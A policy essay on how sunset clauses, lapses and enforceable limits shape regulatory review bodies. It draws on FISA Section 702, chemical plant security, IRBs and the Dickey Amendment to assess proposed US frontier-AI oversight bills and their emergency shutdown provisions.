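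One of the new safeguards was temporary. The law required the FBI to audit every search for an American, but only for two years or until the Attorney General certified that the FBI had an internal process for doing so. A sunset clause can end the limits on a power as well as the power itself, so legislators should check which one a bill's sunset applies to.

### What happened in 2026

The 2024 renewal lasted only two years, which gave Congress an early chance to reconsider the wider class of firms, but Congress focused mostly on other issues.

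In mid-April, House leaders tried to pass a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one. Both failed in a session that ran past 2 a.m., and the House then agreed to a ten-day extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026). On April 29, the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. To win over members of his own party, Speaker Mike Johnson had attached a ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate's Republican majority leader had repeatedly ruled out, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026).

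Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the Senate voted 47 to 52 on June 5 against taking up the House bill. Congress had meanwhile moved Section 702's end date to June 12. The House then rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Locke Step's opinion newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. Locke Step attributes the defeat to Democrats, who refused to support any extension while the president kept Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting Director of National Intelligence, and to 19 Republicans, who objected that the bill did not require a warrant for searches about Americans.

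Section 702 has lapsed, although collection continues under a one-year court approval from March 2026. The lapse repealed the whole title of the act, including the 2024 definition of covered firms, but a simple renewal would restore that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) mentions one bill that would extend the section unchanged and another that would narrow the definition and require warrants. In June the privacy group EPIC was still asking Congress to revise the definition, in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*. None of the changes to the House bill listed by KIOS or Banner and Backbone would revise it.

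Legislators renew a law with one vote on the whole package. A legislator who opposes covering more firms but wants the government to watch foreign spies has to get an amendment adopted or vote against everything. This makes an addition hard to remove once it is in the package, because legislators want to keep the popular parts.

An end date also does not determine which Congress will conduct the review. Democrats were due to take control in January 2027, and Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that administration officials urged Republicans to renew the power before then, because the new Congress would probably impose stronger warrant requirements. By November supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, where members could not easily vote on warrants separately. More than 25 civil society groups objected,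 and the question was still open in the latest reports.

The end date gave privacy advocates bargaining power and made Congress debate the program in public every few years, but it did not make the program smaller. Without it, supporters of wider surveillance could have put the 2024 definition into another bill, perhaps with no new limits on the FBI in return.

Powerful intelligence officials also want to keep Section 702. With a body that reviews AI developers, the companies it inconveniences would instead have the strongest reasons to lobby. Such a body might be more likely to lapse, or to survive only by making concessions to those companies.

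### What the AI bills would let expire

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would end its testing program seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it. But a separate section, which requires developers to take part and bars them from releasing systems if they don't, has no end date.

In the eighth year there would be no program to join, so the ban, read literally, would stop every release, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. A court would more likely decide that the duty had ended with the program, which the sponsors presumably intended but did not write into the bill.

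The ambiguity matters because bargaining over a renewal depends on what everyone expects to happen if the program lapses. In the numerical example, a lapse meant a strictness of 0, so the House could refuse to renew a program that had drifted to 7. If a lapse meant a total ban, a strictness of 10, the House would accept a program at 7 to avoid it, and the end date would preserve the drift instead of correcting it. Adding a sentence to the law that ends the duty and the ban on the same day as the program would prevent this.

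S. 2938 also makes the program's managers write much of the record Congress would use to judge it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy must recommend a permanent framework for overseeing advanced AI, and must update the recommendation every year. The recommendation must suggest changes to oversight or resources, possibly including a new agency. Energy officials know the tests best, so their account is useful, but they are unlikely to conclude that the department should do less. Congress would get no independent reports like those the Texas commission's staff write.

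The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, has a shorter sunset period. It would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and end the section establishing it after three years. That section gives the center 27 duties, including licensing the private auditors of frontier models, developing ways to label synthetic content, listing occupations that should get priority for AI training, and studying how agencies could use AI against fraud. The center would be a general AI office from its first day. The sunset clause might close it after three years, but would not keep it focused on catastrophic risk in the meantime.

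The founding section also authorizes $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and lets the center charge fees that it can spend without further appropriation. Congress could keep funding the center after the budget authorization expired, as it does for many other programs. The fees would also weaken the yearly check through appropriations, so the expiry of the center's powers would be the main occasion for Congress to reconsider its work.

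However, the sunset clause also applies to protections for the companies. The same section keeps the information they give the center confidential and forbids governments to use it to regulate them. If the section expires, a company might reasonably doubt that its old test results are still confidential, which could make it share less in the third year. When Section 702 lapsed, transition rules kept companies' protection from lawsuits in force for existing orders. A similar rule would help here.

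The draft's other three-year limit applies to its override of state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* explains that the override would cover laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. State laws on how people use AI would stand. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the draft gives no federal agency a veto over a model's release. This end date favors regulators, because the states regain their power if Congress does nothing.

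Since the center and the override would both last three years, Congress would probably consider them together. Developers would want to renew the override, and people worried about AI safety would want to keep the center that licenses the auditors, so each side could hold up what the other wanted. The result might be a sensible compromise, or it might be a deal that gives the center new duties in exchange for a longer override. Separate expiration dates would make it easier to judge each on its merits. The draft already included another renewal, an extension through fiscal 2035 of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. That law's long-term renewal had stalled partly over objections to the government's cybersecurity agency.

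California's SB 53 has no end date. For a body that has to last decades, this avoids repeated disputes over whether it should continue. The drawback is that no one has to check whether the body has strayed from its mandate, and the yearly assessment does not fill this gap because it leaves out the law's purpose.

A sunset clause could also encourage the mission creep it is meant to prevent. A licensing board can show Congress how many complaints it handled, but a body that guards against rare disasters would have little to show, because several years without one could mean either that it works or that nobody needed it. Its staff would be tempted to take up more common problems, such as fraud or biased chatbots, so that they had results to report before the reauthorization vote.

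Drafters could reduce that temptation by requiring the renewal report to state which dangerous capabilities the body tested for, how long its reviews took, and every demand it made that was unrelated to a listed harm. They could also leave the core mandate permanent and put end dates on additions. If the 2024 definition of covered firms had carried its own one-year limit, Congress could have let the definition expire while keeping the rest of Section 702. A later Congress could still bundle the two or remove the limit, but somebody would have to propose it, and the addition would no longer survive just because the core did.

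## What happens when a reviewer's authority lapses

If lawmakers don't renew a reviewer's authority before it expires, the result depends on whether the duty to obtain review also ends. If the duty survives, researchers need an approval that nobody can give, and their work stops. If the duty ends too, the work goes ahead without review. Drafters can cause either result by accident, because they tend to put the end date in the section that creates the reviewing body and overlook other sections that refer to it.

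### The Ethics Advisory Board

Federal rules of 1975 barred the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) from funding research on human in vitro fertilization (IVF) until an ethics advisory board had reviewed and advised on the proposal. HEW had no working board until 1978, when Secretary Joseph Califano created one with thirteen members to hold hearings around the country, according to Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board*. The board's 1979 report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, found such research ethically acceptable under certain conditions, including a fourteen-day limit like the one Britain later adopted.

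HEW did not act on the report, and the board ceased to operate in 1980. The rule requiring the board's advice stayed in force, so NIH could not fund the research. Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University, whose proposal had prompted the board's inquiry, died in 1981 without receiving the grant.

Any secretary could have ended the block by appointing a new board, without asking Congress. But many opponents of abortion also opposed embryo research, and by leaving the seats empty, the administrations of the 1980s avoided having to propose a ban or give reasons for one.

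The block applied only to federal money. American fertility clinics began offering IVF in the early 1980s with private funds, using techniques that federally funded scientists could not study. The lapse therefore stopped the research the government would have supervised and left private work without federal ethics review.

Congress removed the requirement in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. Applications started arriving that summer, according to BioWorld, so the rule had probably kept many scientists from applying. NIH could now fund them but was uneasy about doing so without guidelines, so it set up a panel to advise which research was acceptable. *Past Commissions*, an official summary, counts a moratorium of 15 years, longer than the rule was in force without a board. The delay was longer still for much of the field. In December 1994 President Clinton refused to fund the creation of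 embryos for research, and since 1996 Congress has included in the health department's annual budget a ban on funding research that destroys embryos.

The 1993 Act also reversed the default for later disputes. Once a proposal has passed scientific review, the Secretary generally may not refuse it on ethical grounds unless a board convened for the purpose has considered it. The first Trump administration convened such a board for fetal tissue research, and Goldstein (2020) reported in *Trump fetal tissue ethics board urges rejection of nearly all research proposals* that it advised against 13 of 14 proposals. In April 2021 the health department withdrew the requirement to send these proposals to a board, according to *Aborted baby harvesting to continue, HHS dissolves Trump ethics board* (2021) in AFA Journal, a magazine hostile to the change. Proposals then returned to ordinary review and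 did not have to wait for a board that no longer met.

### The chemical security program

The federal program for securing chemical plants against terrorists expired in July 2023, ending the plants' duties under it. The program began in 2007 and required companies to report dangerous chemicals held above set amounts. High-risk sites also had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering areas such as fences, cybersecurity and staff vetting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, approved the plans and inspected the sites. The American Chemistry Council's *By the Numbers* (2024), a lobbying sheet from the main industry group, reports more than 3,000 regulated facilities, 160 inspections a month, and 9,000 names a month checked against the federal terrorist watchlist.

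Congress had already extended the program four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years, but the Senate never voted because Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected shortly before the summer recess. He argued that the program burdened businesses, kept new firms out and duplicated the work of other agencies. The last complaint had some basis, since the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) cites a 2021 audit that found overlapping requirements in six other federal programs, as well as facilities that the rules might miss.

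CISA stopped inspecting sites and could no longer require companies to report chemicals or follow the security plans it had approved. Companies could keep their fences and guards, and CISA kept a voluntary advice service called ChemLock. In Quartz's *The US government is eager to restore powers*, a security director at Brenntag, a large chemical distributor, said that a company of its size would keep its plans in place, but that companies with competing financial pressures might not.

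No company could replace the watchlist checks, since only the government can search the list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Security* (September 2026) that companies and CISA officials considered this the most serious loss. At the old rate, the government would have run about 360,000 checks between the lapse and December 2026. CISA's chemical security staff also fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. The lapse can't explain the whole drop, because nearly all the posts were still filled in the first full fiscal year after it, but work without a legal mandate is easy to cut. Industry representatives told GAO that they had less contact with CISA about weaknesses in their security and had lost experienced people to call.

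According to the news site Legis1, GAO recommended that the department offer voluntary vetting and ask Congress for new authority if necessary, but the department did not agree. CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the program was still closed in November 2026, largely because of one senator's objection.

A review body can lapse even when the companies it regulates support it. One determined opponent and a full calendar were enough to make this program lapse, although the industry's main lobby wanted it back.

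### The cyber information law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust claims and certain lawsuits when they share warnings about hackers with one another or with the government. It also keeps the public from obtaining the shared material through disclosure laws. The act did not create a review body, but it matters to any reviewer that relies on companies to volunteer information.

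Congress set the act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, when the government also shut down. Congress restored it on November 12 until January 30, 2026, then let it lapse for four days before extending it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap law signed in early September moved the expiration date to December 11.

The lapse did not forbid anyone to share information, but legal protection covered only exchanges made before the deadline, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained. The February renewal closed this gap by applying retroactively to the original expiry, according to the legal commentary *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Congress could do so because the act mostly governs liability, but a retroactive renewal of the chemical program could not undo the missed inspections.

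The effects on sharing seem to have been modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call, in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining. Cybersecurity Dive similarly noted that a company that had stopped sharing might not start again for the two months of protection in the first short extension. Daniel's remarks come from one alliance whose members already had reason to cooperate, so they are weak evidence about companies that were reluctant from the start.

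Senator Paul has also blocked a long renewal of this law. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, though that issue has little to do with warnings about hackers. The House's defense bill would extend the act through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first step toward a large government funding bill that he hoped would include the defense bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Senators were still negotiating eight days before the deadline.

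### Why quiet years hurt a reviewer

Lawmakers can learn little from a few years without a disaster. Suppose that terrorists would attack a chemical plant once every 20 years on average without a security program, and that the program halves the rate. The chance of five years without an attack is about 78 percent without the program and 88 percent with it. Five attack-free years are therefore almost as likely if the program is useless, while companies can show every year what compliance cost them.

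The chemical program had this problem. GAO found in 2018 that the department's new performance measure did not capture how much inspected security measures had reduced a facility's vulnerability. The American Chemistry Council's figures for inspections and names checked measure effort rather than safety. Its president wrote in BIC Magazine's *Our chemical facilities are vulnerable to attack, ACC president says* that the program had flagged at least ten people with possible ties to terrorism. Ten is few beside 9,000 checks a month, but stopping even one attacker could be enormously valuable, and nobody can say whether any of the ten was planning an attack.

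The chance of a lapse also depends on the number of renewals. Suppose each renewal has a 0.9 probability of passing on time, regardless of what happened before. A body on a five-year cycle needs renewal at years 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, so its chance of reaching year 30 without a lapse is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. A body on a ten-year cycle needs renewal only at years 10 and 20, so its chance is 81 percent.

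| Length of each term | Renewals before year 30 | No lapse, if each passes with probability 0.9 | No lapse, if each passes with probability 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9 | 39% | 83% |
| 5 years | 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 7 years | 4 | 66% | 92% |
| 10 years | 2 | 81% | 96% |

The 0.9 chance of renewal is an assumption, not an estimate from past laws, and the chemical and cyber laws can't provide one because they were chosen as examples of laws that lapsed. The real chance also varies a lot. Every year for about three decades, Congress has renewed its ban on funding research that destroys embryos. If each renewal had a probability of 0.9, there would be only a 4 percent chance of that. The ban has committed supporters and is part of a budget that Congress eventually has to pass. For a body that guards against rare disasters, the chance of renewal might fall over time as legislators forget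 why they created it.

Short extensions also add expiration dates. The 2015 cyber law came up for renewal four times in less than fifteen months. Each extension avoided or ended a gap but gave opponents another chance to block the law. The length of a lapse also matters. The four-day lapse in 2026 did little harm compared with the lapse of more than three years at the chemical plants.

### Planning for a missed date

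A drafter should first find every duty that depends on the reviewer. Under the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the authority to license AI auditors would expire after three years. Large developers that did not meet the audit requirements would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call. Unless the draft ties the licenses or the audit duty to that date, developers could need an audit when no one had the authority to license auditors, much as IVF researchers needed advice from a board that no longer met.

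Some duties don't need a reviewer. A chemical company can follow its security plan whether or not an inspector comes, and an AI developer can keep records and test its models. The law could make those duties permanent and suspend only the ones that require someone else's approval. If Congress had done this in the chemical program, inspections would still have stopped in 2023, but companies would have remained legally bound by their plans.

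**Automatic short extensions** would deal with deadlines missed because of a recess or a shutdown. Texas gives an agency up to a year to finish its business if the legislature does not renew it. A rule adding 180 days would have covered both gaps in the cyber law, though not the chemical program's. The statute itself should grant a single extension, because an agency that can keep postponing its own deadline doesn't have to persuade lawmakers to renew it. Under a 2025 executive order, for example, agencies can postpone the expiry dates of some federal energy rules by up to five years at a time, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends ‘Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting’ Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

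Extra time also reduces the pressure to act. Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*, argues that Congress has no need to hurry a renewal of Section 702, because surveillance under the lapsed power can continue until March 2027. He has a point, but for a reviewer of dangerous technology, a little less urgency seems acceptable if it avoids an accidental gap.

A **fallback reviewer** is another body that the law names in advance to take over. The closest precedent is the NIH panel of the early 1990s, but NIH improvised it after Congress had removed the old requirement. Naming a fallback keeps reviews going, but it changes the bargaining. In the earlier example, the House wanted a strictness of 3 and the Senate 5. If the fallback would review at 4, the House would rather let a reviewer operating at 5 expire. The fallback should therefore apply the same standards,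 including the same limits on which harms count, so that nobody gains by waiting for it. It also needs qualified staff, and few agencies have spare experts on advanced AI.

Putting an end date only on added powers protects a reviewer's core authority from these risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a permanent duty to review new chemicals before companies make them, but when Congress gave it wider power to charge fees for such work in 2016, it set a ten-year limit on that power. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the stopgap law of September 2026 extended the power to December 11. The approaching deadline helped prompt hearings in both chambers on changing the law, and Congress postponed the changes without putting the review of chemicals at risk. Losing the fees would still slow the EPA's decisions, and a company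 cannot start making a new chemical until the EPA has decided.

Lawmakers can also require **review without expiry**. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years, but the old standards stay in force if the review is late. The EPA has often missed this deadline, and environmental groups have had to sue to get a decision. Keeping the old rules during a delay protects the public much better than having no rules, but it also leaves mission creep uncorrected.

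Congress could strengthen such a review by guaranteeing a floor vote on a bill to narrow or close the body, with the body continuing if the bill fails. One senator could then no longer end a program by blocking a vote, though either chamber can change its procedures. Opponents would have to win the vote and get the president's signature, so a guaranteed vote would correct less agency drift than an end date.

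## Who can enforce a limit

End dates and guaranteed votes rely on lawmakers, who look at a reviewer every few years at most. Most mission creep happens between those checks, in single cases where a board asks a researcher for something outside its authority. The researcher needs to be able to object then and get an answer from someone other than the board. This suggests that a limit on a reviewer works only if someone harmed by a breach can invoke it. The record of the review boards mostly supports that claim, but Congress's restriction on gun research shows that a limit can also have far too strong an effect without anyone taking it to court.

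### The board's last word

Section 46.112 of the Common Rule, in the edition HHS published in 2021, bars university officials from approving a study that their board has not approved. Universities collect overhead on federal grants, so without this rule a dean trying to balance a budget might overrule a board's justified concerns.

When a board is wrong, the researcher bears the consequences. If the board rejects her study, it must give written reasons and let her respond, but her response goes to the same board. If the board only demands changes, it must notify her but does not have to give reasons, so it can keep asking for changes until her funding runs out without ever rejecting the study.

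The AAUP read 28 organizations' responses to the government's 2011 notice. Every organization that mentioned appeals wanted the rule to require universities to offer them, but the revised rule still does not. Where a university does offer appeals, under section 46.112 a panel can reverse a refusal only if it is itself a properly constituted review board.

Federal officials cannot easily help either. The rule gives the heads of federal agencies the final judgment on whether an activity is covered, but it gives researchers no procedure for requesting that judgment. When historians obtained a favorable opinion in 2003, many boards did not change their practices.

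### The right to say that a limit applies

The history of the exemptions comes close to testing the claim. According to AAUP, the 1981 exemptions provoked relatively few complaints about academic freedom for more than a decade. In 1995 the health department recommended that researchers no longer decide for themselves whether their work was exempt, and complaints then multiplied. AAUP attributes the recommendation to public anger over 1993 newspaper reports about government radiation experiments during and after the Second World War. The department had not found that researchers were misjudging risks.

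The recommendation changed who could invoke the list of exempt research without shortening the list. According to the AAUP, this effectively made exempt research nonexempt. In 2011, the government conceded that the restriction "appears to slow research without adding significant protection to subjects."

This evidence has limits. The government had narrowed the exemption for interviews in 1991, and the wave of federal enforcement in the late 1990s would have made boards stricter anyway. AAUP is also a party to the dispute and doesn't say how many complaints there were. But the timing fits, and an exemption seems unlikely to restrain a board that decides when it applies.

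The AAUP would again let researchers decide whether their own work is exempt from review, and have universities discipline those who knew or should have known that it was too risky to be exempt. It argues that disagreements would mostly concern borderline cases, which boards are no better placed to judge. That seems right for interviews, where a mistake usually does limited damage. It would be a poor rule for work that could cause a catastrophe, because punishing a developer afterward would not undo the harm. A body that reviews such work needs a way for developers to challenge its scope before the review ends, but developers cannot decide the challenge themselves.

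### What federal inspectors look for

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversee about 2,300 review boards in the United States. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) examined that oversight. In fiscal years 2010 to 2021, the FDA completed 1,599 inspections and OHRP completed 88, or about seven a year. At that rate, OHRP would need more than 220 years to inspect all 1,641 organizations whose boards it oversees.

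The inspectors look for research subjects who got too little protection. The violations GAO describes include consent forms that did not explain the risks well enough, boards that approved studies without enough information, poor minutes and missing written procedures. None involves a board that reviewed something outside its authority or asked too much of a researcher.

The office's best-known case in the report concerns a trial that compared oxygen levels for premature infants. In 2013 the office found that the board at the University of Alabama at Birmingham had approved consent forms that left out foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death at the lower oxygen level. Whether or not that finding was right, other boards could protect themselves by requiring consent forms to list more risks.

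The government also lacks the data to notice mission creep. Boards report how many studies they review, but GAO found that one organization with eight boards had reported their combined total for each board. The office does not verify the figures, so they cannot show whether boards are reviewing more than they used to.

GAO was answering three senators who had asked whether existing standards adequately protected participants, according to the Office of Sen. Warren (2023). A researcher who thought a board demanded too much would have little to report anyway, because the Common Rule mostly sets minimum requirements, and a board that exceeds them has usually not broken the rule.

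The office can suspend a university's permission to do federally funded research on people. Even a small chance of that is alarming, although the office inspected few institutions and imposed no restrictions on any of them in those 12 years. Only boards that do too little risk the penalty, so careful administrators will ask their boards to do more.

Environmental law had a similar imbalance. Opponents of a project could sue an agency for studying too little, so agencies wrote enormous impact statements. Reviewers in both systems came to do more of what nobody could punish them for.

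### Review by the university's own choice

Federal rules did not require some of the boards' expansion. A university that wants federal money for research on people has to file an assurance, a written promise to follow the rules. When AAUP wrote, a university could design its own protections for participants in studies without federal money, but most sent those studies to the review board too. AAUP says they did so because they feared lawsuits from participants and did not want to put their federal funds at risk.

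A university that ticked the box on the compliance form promised the government that it would apply the federal rules to unfunded studies too, which allowed federal officials to investigate those studies. Some universities left the box blank but made only modest changes, for example by approving low-risk unfunded studies for more than a year at a time.

In 2011 the government asked for comments on requiring universities that received some federal money for research on people to apply the rules to all such research. The organizations whose comments the AAUP read were divided. The 2017 revision instead removed the box that universities could check to extend the rules voluntarily. Section 46.103 now requires an assurance only for research that a federal agency conducts or supports.

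Removing the box ended the federal commitment but did not require any university to review less. Iowa State could still require approval for dissertation interviews, and a professor there could not object that the Common Rule forbids it. Nobody seems to have measured how many universities reduced their reviews afterward, and GAO's study excluded research outside the federal rules.

A tighter federal definition cannot stop this kind of mission creep, because the university is using its own authority over its staff and students. The people harmed would have to invoke something else, such as a faculty contract or, at a public university, the First Amendment. The AAUP makes this kind of argument against reviewing interviews. It points out that nobody needs a board's permission to ask a neighbor how she plans to vote, and that the question is no more dangerous when a researcher asks it.

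Congress could go further and deny funding to universities that review excluded work. But a university has some legitimate interest in what its employees do in its name, and it may be liable if they hurt someone. A milder law would require the board to state which demands come from federal rules and which from the university's own policy, so that researchers would at least know whom to challenge.

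### The Dickey Amendment

The restriction on gun research had the opposite problem from the limits on review boards, which nobody can enforce. In 1993 a study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that keeping a gun at home was associated with a higher risk of being killed there. The National Rifle Association then campaigned to close the CDC's injury center.

Congress kept the center but added a sentence to the budget law of September 1996 that barred the CDC from using its injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control." The sentence became known as the Dickey Amendment, after Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican in the House. Congress also cut $2.6 million from the center's budget, the amount the center had spent on firearms research the year before, and later directed the same sum to research on brain injuries.

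The sentence did not mention research. A study that counts shootings does not promote gun control, although people may cite it in support. But the CDC could infer from the budget cut how Congress might read the sentence, and it all but stopped funding firearms research. In the budget for 2012, Congress placed a similar restriction on NIH. President Obama directed the CDC to resume the research in January 2013, but Congress did not provide the $10 million he requested.

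In March 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress kept the sentence but clarified, in a report accompanying the budget law, that the CDC had authority to study the causes of gun violence. The clarification came more than 21 years after the original sentence and brought no new money. In December 2019, Congress provided $25 million for the 2020 fiscal year, half for the CDC and half for NIH.

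The CDC was funding research, not reviewing it, but the sentence resembles a harm limit because it told officials which purpose to avoid. No court enforced it, but the people who wanted it obeyed had allies on the committees that set the CDC's budget, and that was enough to make officials comply. Excessive caution harmed researchers who might have won grants and members of the public who might have learned from their work. Neither group had a right to a grant or to a ruling on what "promote" meant.

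A limit can be effective without lawsuits if somebody can punish a breach in another way. People harmed by excessive caution also need a remedy, so that the limit isn't applied beyond its wording.

One more sentence in 1996, stating that research on the causes of gun injuries was not promotion, might have achieved much of that. It would not have replaced the money, and a hostile committee could have cut the budget again. But the CDC could have cited it, and Congress would have had to ban the research openly if it wanted a ban.

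The same thing could happen to an AI review body. If its law forbade it to "restrict lawful speech," a nervous official might stop testing whether a chatbot gives useful instructions for making nerve gas, because everything a chatbot produces is text. The drafter should state that testing for the listed dangers never counts as restricting speech.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives developers much stronger protection than the Common Rule gives researchers. Section 8 (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need their agreement.

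Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too close. The developer has until March 11 to request a hearing. If it requests one on the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 10. The provisional order expires on April 15 at the latest, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order based on written findings. A final order issued that day would expire on July 14. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

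Because of the expiry dates, inaction favors the developer. An official who loses interest in a case, or cannot renew the finding, can no longer block the model. Nothing limits the number of renewals, though, so a determined Secretary could block a model for years.

According to Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing, but this helps developers less than it seems to. The Secretary runs the hearing or chooses the officer who does, and needs only "adequate evidence." In court, the developer has to show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful, which is difficult on technical questions. It would have a better chance disputing the meaning of words such as "impending," since judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

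Courts also cannot review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire on April 15, a developer could lose 45 days of business without a judge deciding whether the order was justified. The bill reduces the risk of abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force meanwhile unless the court decides otherwise. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days and lift it once the danger has passed. A researcher with a grievance against a review board has no comparable protections.

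### Private reviewers under the same bill

Section 8 covers only emergency orders. The licensed private organizations would do most of the reviewing under the bill, and the bill gives them different incentives.

The Under Secretary must revoke a reviewer's license if the models it has verified prove inadequately protected. The reviewer can defend itself by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer did not carry it out. The bill has no penalty for recommending too much, so reviewers, like university boards, are safest flagging every possible weakness.

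Two features work against this. The reviewer is largely immune from lawsuits if a model it assessed causes a catastrophe, which should reduce its fear. The developer also chooses which licensed reviewer to hire, so a reviewer that makes pointless demands could lose the client.

Drug companies already have a similar choice. Independent review boards, which do not belong to the institutions doing the research, reviewed 25 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021, according to GAO. Because companies can go elsewhere, these boards are probably quicker and less intrusive, but they are also tempted to please their customers. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of the three independent boards tested approved a study of a fictitious medical device.

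The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether the AI reviewers are independent of the industry, but would not require it to check whether they make excessive demands. Developers could complain to the Under Secretary, but the bill creates no appeal against a reviewer's findings.

### A judge first, or a judge afterward

Anthropic's draft bill would involve a court from the start. As Baker Botts summarizes it, only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced in July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, takes a third approach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its main terms.

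| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Department of Homeland Security |
| What must have happened | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, near-term risk of a listed kind | A covered incident |
| Role of other federal agencies | Barred from acting on the same ground | Barred from suspending the model | Commerce and intelligence officials consulted |

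Whether an order should take effect before a judge reviews it depends on how bad the danger is. Suppose a judge needs 14 days to decide, and a mistaken order halts a product for 45 days at a loss of $50 million in sales a day, or $2.25 billion in total. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of causing a disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, waiting for the judge adds an expected loss of about $14 million, so the order is worthwhile only if the Secretary is more than 99 percent likely to be right. If it would cost $1 trillion, waiting adds about $14 billion, and the order is worthwhile even if the Secretary is only 14 percent likely to be right.

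These numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the cost of a mistake, since customers would buy from a competitor in the meantime. On these numbers, going to a judge first seems reasonable for dangers near the bill's $1 billion floor but not for a pandemic. Judges can act within hours when a government lawyer presents a convincing emergency, so Anthropic's route is not as slow as it sounds. But a judge who is told that thousands may die will probably be reluctant to refuse, so the route may also protect developers less than it seems to. Anthropic would benefit from any delay, although that does not make its proposal wrong.

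The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not apply to the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill.

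In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, wanted it passed before then.

### One authority or several

The FRONTIER Act would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to stop or restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it. Among the AI bills, this is the clearest example of a limit that the injured party can invoke.

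The exclusive authority clause would also address a weakness of narrow mandates, since other reviewers take up whatever the first one is barred from doing. Without the clause, an agency that disliked the time limits in section 8 could look for a vaguer power in another law. Exclusive authority also makes clear whom to blame. One department would send Congress every order, so Congress could judge whether that department was going too far.

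But the clause applies only to action based at least substantially on that ground. An agency that stopped a model by citing consumer fraud or export controls would argue that it had not relied on catastrophic risk, and a judge would have to decide whether the stated reason was a pretext. The clause also doesn't cover the private reviewers' demands, which developers would face far more often than emergency orders.

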